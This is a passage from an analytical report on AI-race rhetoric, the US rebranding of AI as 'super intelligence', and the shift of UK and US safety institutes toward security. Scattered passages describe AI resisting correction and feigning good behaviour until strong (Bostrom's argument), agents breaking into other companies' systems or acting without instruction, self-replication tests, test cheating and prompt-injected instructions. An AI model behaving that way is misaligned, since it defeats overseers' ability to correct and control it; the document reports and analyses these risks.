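Critics objected early. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race, and of someone winning that race. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, argued in 2019 that AI is a family of general tools rather than a weapon, so "arms race" describes it badly. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, agreed in 2021 that military spending on AI did not amount to an arms race. But he thought fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to cut testing short, which is the same danger the racing model describes.

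Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, point out that the space race had a finish line, the Moon landing, whereas states can go on adding military AI capabilities indefinitely. They argue that a country could win such a contest for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it, and that officials who want this should say so. The best reply uses an idea from Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the racing model. In his 2014 book, quoted in an essay published by the Lowy Institute, he uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a technological lead big enough for "complete world domination". An AI that could improve itself might open up such a lead within weeks, in which case the finish line would be the point at which it started improving itself.

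Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns in AI have so far diminished as inputs grew, and a self-improving system would still need chips and electricity. Their inference from past systems is reasonable but may not hold for future ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that he expected progress could continue until AI improved itself, and that nobody was ready for the consequences. If he is right, the race has a finish line and the racing model applies in full, including its high probability of disaster.

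A race also needs at least two competitors trying to win. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Transformer gives evidence for this. China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, not counting Chinese state funding.

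On the Chinese side, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with far less money and fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced the first one, and the Lowy Institute's essayist judges that China is behind, but not by years. China also has more room to grow in electricity. It built about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to roughly a third of all the capacity installed in the United States. (Arbel and Tokson, who raise the point, wrongly say this exceeded the capacity of the whole American grid.) The historian Niall Ferguson accepts that the contest is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers,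 and treats the lack of control as the problem.

These replies show that China *could* compete for AGI, but not that its leaders intend to. The same distinction applied to Soviet missiles in 1958. Published plans are weak evidence of intentions, since a government that was racing might not announce it. But the burden of proof should fall on people who want to relax safety rules because of what China is doing, and they have mostly cited Chinese capability.

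Finally, Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI doesn't last the way the prize for winning a race should. On their view, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models in order to train their own. Sometimes rivals benefit just from seeing that something can be done, as when OpenAI's first reasoning model showed competitors where to direct their efforts.

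Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories and manufacturing know-how, which are hard to copy. But AI depends on chips made with those same machines, so part of an American lead might last. Even a short lead could matter if a war or a major cyberattack came during it. Arbel and Tokson think American superiority is worth having, but they object to treating it as so valuable that officials no longer weigh costs against benefits, which they would do for drugs or cars.

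Some criticisms of the race conflict with each other. Arbel and Tokson think the prize is small, while Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume it is enormous and argue against racing for that reason. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a rival that cares about its survival has reason to attack before the leader builds it. A race would also make it more likely that the developers lose control of the system, or that the winner's new power destroys its own democracy. Higher stakes make these dangers worse, so a politician cannot make the race safe by insisting that the stakes are high.

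### Testing the message on the public

Talk of an AI race might influence policy by changing what voters want. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a 2018 GovAI survey of 2,000 Americans. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second read the nationalist argument that America must stay ahead, with the quotation from the leaked memo. A third read that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents and war, with a warning from Elon Musk. The fourth read the same text as the third, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of the world.

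All four groups then rated the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race. The averages here come from the published answers, excluding "don't know" answers, and use a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Message | People | Agreed | Disagreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 0.62 |
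| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 0.54 |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 0.61 |

Only the war message had a statistically detectable effect, lowering support for military spending, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27 percent decrease, but the share of people who agreed fell by just three points, so the figure makes sense only as a proportion of the average score. In their summary, they write that the message "slightly decreases" support. The nationalist message did not increase support for military spending, and no message clearly changed how many people wanted to cooperate with China.

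The experiment does not show that race talk is harmless. Even the group with no extra message had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that claim. It tested one short text on ordinary citizens, not on the people who write defence budgets. The respondents also saw little conflict between competing and cooperating. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

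More recent polls show a similar mixture, though they measure attitudes rather than the effect of a message. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. Three times as many Americans said China was the more advanced country as said the United States was. Yet a poll reported by TIME found that a large majority of voters doubted that competition with China was a reason to race ahead without regulation. Many people evidently want both to lead and to regulate, which politicians seldom offer when they talk about the race.

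### How belief in a race can start one

The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). One of their objections is that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. If so, by racing, the country gives up an outcome it could have had, in which neither side races.

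Arbel and Tokson describe the process as a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. Officials in Washington announce a race, raise spending and restrict exports. Officials in Beijing see this as an attempt to hold China down, so they invest more themselves. Washington then cites that investment as proof that it was right about the race. This can happen without anyone lying, and the first step can be an honest mistake.

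In the racing model, such talk increases the risk even if the technology has not changed, because it raises the enmity between teams and discourages them from merging. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another, but they also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

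There is little direct evidence that this is happening. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the gathering that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. China has also sped up work on its own chips since the American restrictions. But it had already set targets in 2015, years before the restrictions, for making more of its own chips, so the restrictions probably hastened an existing policy.

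Xi has avoided describing AI development as a race, at least in public. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he told a Shanghai conference in July 2026, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This may show that China is not racing, but a country in second place would say the same thing, since it gains the most from sharing. Trump offered a similar explanation, claiming that Beijing wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. Officials who believe in the race can interpret even an offer to cooperate as a competitive tactic.

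## How "superintelligence" became a government term

"Superintelligence" began as a name for a machine that nobody knew how to build. Advisers later used the word, and the related term AGI, to argue first for a crash programme and then for a new form of deterrence. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the US executive branch to use "superintelligence" for all AI, including kinds of software that offices had been running for years.

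### What researchers meant by it

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" in a 1965 paper. Such a machine would far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

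Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind the racing model, gave the idea its current name and definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. No system in 2014 came close to meeting the definition.

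Most of Bostrom's book is about why such a system might escape control. He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. Whatever its goal, it would usually do better by staying switched on and gathering resources, so it would have a reason to resist people who wanted to correct it. It might also realise this early and behave well until it was strong enough to resist, so good behaviour in testing would prove little. Critics dispute these steps, especially the assumption that an AI system would single-mindedly pursue one fixed goal. But researchers on both sides were arguing about a future system, mainly about whether anyone could control it.

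### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. In November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" predicted a government AGI project, the commission's first listed recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

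They described AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part is an ordinary definition of AGI, but the second comes close to Bostrom's superintelligence, so a legislator could not tell which of these two very different levels of capability the money was meant to fund.

The commissioners proposed two measures, neither of which dealt with controlling the resulting AI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the industry's orders its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them before others.

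One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for this in the commission's report threadbare. The commissioners had documented Beijing's ambitions in AI generally, but a government can spend heavily on factory robots and face recognition without trying to build AGI. Scholars who later read China's national plans found the same gap between general AI ambitions and a pursuit of AGI (see the previous section). The commissioners could have argued that AGI was worth having whatever China did, but that would have been a reason to fund research, not to hurry.

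The nuclear comparison fits in one way the commissioners probably did not intend. American scientists built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind, but the Manhattan Project continued. In other respects the comparison is weak. The physicists knew what they were building and could tell when they had succeeded, whereas researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. A bomb also has no goals of its own, so a plan modelled on the Manhattan Project does not obviously address Bostrom's problem.

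The Manhattan Project analogy outlasted the proposal. In November 2025 Trump applied it to the urgency and ambition of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI and government data. The programme's stated aim was scientific discovery, not AGI. Congress was more cautious, and used the defence act for 2026 to require the Pentagon to form a steering committee on future AI, including AGI. This is closer to how researchers use the term, since the committee's job is to prepare for systems that do not yet exist.

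### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction; Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, at the time. They kept the research meaning of superintelligence and took the danger of losing control seriously. They also opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that a huge desert facility would be visible to satellites and that China would not wait for the Americans to finish.

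Their alternative starts from what a rival would expect. Suppose China learns that the United States is close to building superintelligence. The Americans may gain an advantage that leaves China defenceless if they keep control of the system, and if they lose control, it endangers everyone, including China. China therefore has reason to stop the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Large AI projects are also easy to damage. If each government knows that the other can and will sabotage a bid for dominance, neither gains much by making one.

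Hendrycks and his co-authors called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the cold war standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The sabotage could start with spying and with insiders who quietly spoil a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, to bombing the data centres.

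They thought this kind of deterrence already existed in some form and that governments should make it more stable. They recommended that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to inspect one another's projects. They most wanted to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which they treated as a line states should not cross. Their wider strategy also included keeping AI chips and models away from terrorists and making more chips in the United States.

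Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied within days that the nuclear comparison was misleading. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, based on a judgment about how far a rival's research has progressed. An attack might also have no lasting effect, because the rival could rebuild its data centre or hold copies of the model elsewhere.

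Uncertainty about a rival's progress matters because a government may gain by striking even when the rival is probably not about to succeed. Suppose it rates the harm from losing its independence at 100 and the harm from a sabotage campaign, including the risk of war, at 5. Assuming the attack would work, it gains by striking whenever it believes the chance that its rival is about to succeed is above 5 percent. A large new data centre and a few rumours might push its estimate that high. If it rated the loss of independence at 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent, and nearly all strikes made at that threshold would hit projects that were not about to succeed.

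The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed to the same weakness in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can count buildings but cannot detect a better algorithm, and a government might miss a real breakthrough or just as easily believe in one that hadn't happened. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge of a rival, that spies and hackers can learn much about what AI companies are doing, and that governments can clarify vague red lines by talking to each other. They also asked what critics would propose instead, since they thought an unrestrained race looked worse and a treaty would also need to be enforced.

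That is a fair challenge to anyone who prefers a race. It is a weaker answer to the worry about false alarms, because a government may still attack based on information it knows is imperfect. Talks and inspections would help most here, but they require some of the trust whose absence made sabotage attractive.

Schmidt had already shown that he could get recommendations into law, so the idea had an advocate who could influence policy. But the Action Plan that the White House published four months later was about winning, and officials who want dominance have little use for a strategy in which no country can safely seek it.

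### The order of 29 September 2026

Trump adopted the term because he objected to the word "artificial". On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that it makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he added that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that he was rebranding AI with an existing technical term. Companies had already begun using that term more loosely. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg renamed Meta's AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", by which he meant something like a very good assistant.

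On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Press reports described it as renaming AI in general, and the full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, confirms this. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set (as summarised in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*).

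In the order's opening section, however, Trump wrote that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate human intelligence and "increasingly represent" a new era. That could describe a handful of the most capable models. The order therefore uses the best systems to justify the name but applies it to all AI systems.

Trump also gave his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that would reflect the capabilities praised in the order's opening. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the term could again refer to a threshold, though not necessarily Bostrom's. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal.

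For now, the order doesn't change statutes, earlier regulations or existing contracts, and it puts no duty on private companies. Trump has gone further in public, posting on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", as Arnold & Porter report. He later announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The commission gave no details at the time. A binding rule would normally need a formal process with an analysis of costs, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

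Officials defended the new name as accurate, writing in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) that it "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology. Reporters saw an attempt to improve the image of an unpopular industry. Hindustan Times cited a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Both explanations could be true, but neither involves the danger that led Good and Bostrom to write about such machines. The order does not mention risk, safety or control.

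### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from "hack[ing] or access[ing] technical systems in unintended ways", according to the copy Trump posted, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This promise responded to recent admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring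 to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also in the group, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

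N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report, describes the force's charter, which Politico obtained before the force's first meeting. Other members come from bodies including the National Security Agency and the health department. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advises on national security, and David Sacks advises on technology. The force has 120 days, which Wiles can extend. It must report on AI's risks, including threats to civil liberties and cybersecurity, and on the possible harm from too much regulation. It must also review how AI companies tell the government about security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The charter makes the companies ultimately responsible for the risks.

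The force adopted this charter on 15 October, so the 120 days end in February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force's leaders also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers at that meeting. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for companies to report such incidents.

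Two days before that meeting, the Justice Department had set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced in November. Its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is about "the misuse of SI" by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The wrongdoer is always a person using AI as a tool, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's concern. Under the order, "misuse of superintelligence" is a correct description of a phishing scam, though it would be an odd one in Bostrom's usage.

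Beijing did not adopt the new word. After Trump met Xi in September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said that both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese government's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Diplomats can hold the same meetings under two names, but if the two governments ever tried to negotiate limits on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, they would first have to establish that the American side did not mean all AI.

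### What the old meaning could do

A word for a threshold lets people say that nobody has reached it yet and propose rules for what should happen before anyone does. Federal officials who follow the order lose a convenient way to do either. The White House used "super intelligence" to describe America.gov, a portal where people can ask questions about government services. A reader who sees the term there could reasonably think a researcher is exaggerating when they warn that superintelligence could escape human control.

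The confusion affects legislation too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that would pause the development of the most advanced AI, and after the midterm elections Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Some researchers have asked for a similar ban. As the executive branch uses the term, a ban on "super intelligence" would also cover spam filters. Opponents could exploit this, but drafters can avoid the problem by defining the term in the bill.

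The damage is limited. Researchers did precise work under the label "artificial intelligence," which was also loose and was chosen partly to please a funder. They can still write "artificial superintelligence" or describe the capability they mean. An official report that lists the models it covers will be clear under either name. The order is likely to matter most in speeches and news stories, where people rarely define their terms.

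Some worries about control reached the official agenda that autumn. The accord's clause on unintended hacking and the study of "model control" both deal with AI systems that do things their developers did not want. But the companies' disclosures explain this better than the new name does. Agents had broken into real organisations, and lawmakers and executives were already calling for a slowdown. Every task in the charter would still make sense if "super intelligence" were replaced with "AI" throughout. Trump continued to dismiss the warnings and repeatedly called them a "hoax", Hindustan Times reported.

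Officials also adopted a narrower version of the problem than Good and Bostrom described. The force treats a misbehaving model much as a regulator treats a faulty product, requiring the company to test it, report failures and fix them. That suits current systems, whose failures people can usually notice and repair. It would not help with a system that could hide its intentions until people could no longer correct it, because the first report would come too late. The science advisers could still examine that case in their study.

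The force's leaders have mostly described the danger as coming second. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in remarks quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), and he argued that being first would make the other risks easier to address. In a television interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor acknowledged concerns about controlling more capable systems but expected safeguards to develop alongside the technology. He advised companies that believed they were releasing products they could not control to take their existing legal duties seriously. He also said in the interview that there was "no magical kill switch", by which he meant that America could not make its adversaries stop, though researchers use that phrase for the problem of shutting down an AI that resists being shut down.

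## How the meaning of safety changed in government and defence use

In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever causes it, and security means protection against somebody who intends harm. A dam that cracks because of bad concrete is a safety failure, and one that a saboteur blows up is a security failure. AI researchers have used "safety" for both, as well as for biased decisions and systems that escape human control. In 2025 the British and American governments turned their AI safety institutes towards security. Meanwhile, AI developers were offering models to armed forces and describing their tests in terms that often already meant something else to engineers and officers.

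### What the safety institutes set out to do

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, in the week of an international summit at Bletchley Park. British ministers wanted theirs to study the full range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but cannot order companies to follow them. The institute's strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST, gave the institute two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

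In practice, both institutes concentrated on a narrower set of dangers. Their joint test of an Anthropic model in November 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, but not bias. The American institute's draft guidelines on misuse, published by NIST, had one appendix on chemical and biological risks and another on cyberattacks.

### From safety to security

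In his Paris speech of 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). He said it would be won by building things such as reliable power plants and chip factories. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and suggested that large companies might ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain, but for most of the speech he used "safety" to mean regulation and control of what people may say, rather than tests of whether a system works.

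Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, partly because British officials thought it did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle said the change would bring a "renewed focus", but also that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

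eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the founding mandate. A Politico headline had Britain dancing to Vance's tune. The timing does suggest that British ministers wanted to please Washington, but they could hardly have arranged a new police-oriented team and a partnership with Anthropic in three days. If American politics influenced them, Trump's election the previous November is a likelier cause than the speech.

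Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, for example through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He ended with a danger the announcement had not mentioned. Citing an international scientific report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

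In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had no power to regulate, however, and Lutnick gave the renamed centre a remit that was largely about national security.

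| Risk or task | British institute after February 2025 | American centre after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and individual rights | Dropped and passed to other officials | Dropped |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Added | Absent |
| Loss of human control | Absent from the announcement, present in Kyle's letter | Absent |
| Foreign models | Kyle ordered tests of models wherever they came from | Added: a search for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems |
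| Economic competition | Public confidence was meant to speed up the use of AI | Added: assess the state of competition and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Lutnick also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Evaluators can show that a model writes working malware much more easily than they can show that a future model would resist correction, so this focus tends to exclude the danger that worried Bostrom and Good.

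In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that the British institute had limited itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this with worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is sound. The objection was a fair reading of the announcement but a less fair reading of Kyle's letter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Kyle described a more limited job for the laboratory, helping to assess whether advanced AI could assist dangerous science.

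### What the institutes did under their new names

The British institute kept more of its original agenda than its new name suggests. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tasks that test whether a model could copy itself onto other computers without human help. That summer it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its December 2025 report on AI trends covered weapons and hacking, but also loss of control and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, a social harm that can occur without a criminal or foreign enemy.

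CAISI also continued to test models. By June 2026 it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Older agreements continued after being renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions. In March 2026 the centre published a report on monitoring AI systems after release, which recorded repeated calls for guidance on tracking incidents (NIST, 2026). Its researchers have also written about models that cheat on tests, a standard topic in AI safety.

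But the centre's priorities had changed. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison. This was a test for political bias, which officials had supposedly dropped as a subject, but the new remit allowed it because the suspected influence was foreign. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. Of these, only secure deployment plainly includes harm to the people who use the technology.

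MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The testing supports MacKenzie's reading, while the list of priorities supports Carvao's. The same test of whether a model can help with hacking could be used to assess the model's dangers for the public or China's progress in AI for the White House.

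By late 2026 the American centre was publishing much less. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had no permanent leader, and officials had reportedly asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the news agency that treating model safety as a national security matter encouraged secrecy and drew attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought access to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money.

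The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft U.S. House bill from June 2026, would write the centre into law for five years and authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill would leave the publication of evaluations to the centre's director and bar governments from regulating companies with information those companies supply. The draft does not use the word "safety", but it still includes safety research under the heading of "security and reliability", namely work on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour under unusual conditions, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

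The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's order of September 2026. The remit on NIST's CAISSI web page is nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

One of the dropped risks then reappeared in cybersecurity guidance. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. If an agent transfers money because a criminal has hidden an instruction in a web page, the agencies treat the transfer as an instructed action, since a person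 caused it. If the agent makes the same transfer without being told to, because it found the company's account useful for finishing its task, they treat it as a control incident.

The agencies advise companies to give agents as little access as possible and to assume that the agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the system around them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also lists confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. Security engineers give similar advice about human intruders. Applying it to the AI itself preserves much of what researchers meant by loss of control, at least for failures that people can see.

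### Safety and security in Chinese

A Chinese reader could easily have missed Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy notes, so a literal translation gives the institute the same name before and after. Chinese speakers can make the distinction by adding another word. *Gongneng anquan* (functional safety) deals with failing brakes and valves, *wangluo anquan* (network security) deals with hackers, and *guojia anquan* (national security) includes, for the Chinese government, the security of Communist Party rule. On its own, *anquan* can refer to any of these.

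The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safe" and "secure", which affects texts that the United States and China must agree on. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States had drafted and China co-sponsored. The translators had already used *anquan* for "safe", so they translated "secure" as *kekao*, meaning reliable. The Chinese title therefore refers to reliability where the English one refers to protection against attackers. This difference does little harm in a non-binding resolution, and a broad word may even make agreement easier, much as shared objects helped collectors and zoologists work together at the Berkeley museum.

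The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which could lead to disputes over a treaty. Suppose two governments agree to report AI safety incidents to each other but to keep security incidents secret. The Chinese version would use *anquan* in both clauses unless its drafters defined each term. When a Chinese official proposes cooperation on AI *anquan*, an English translator has to guess whether the proposal concerns faulty models, cyberattacks or politically dangerous content. Drafters can avoid much of this ambiguity by describing events, such as an agent gaining access to a system without being instructed to, instead of relying on "safety" or "security".

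### How engineers decide what is safe enough

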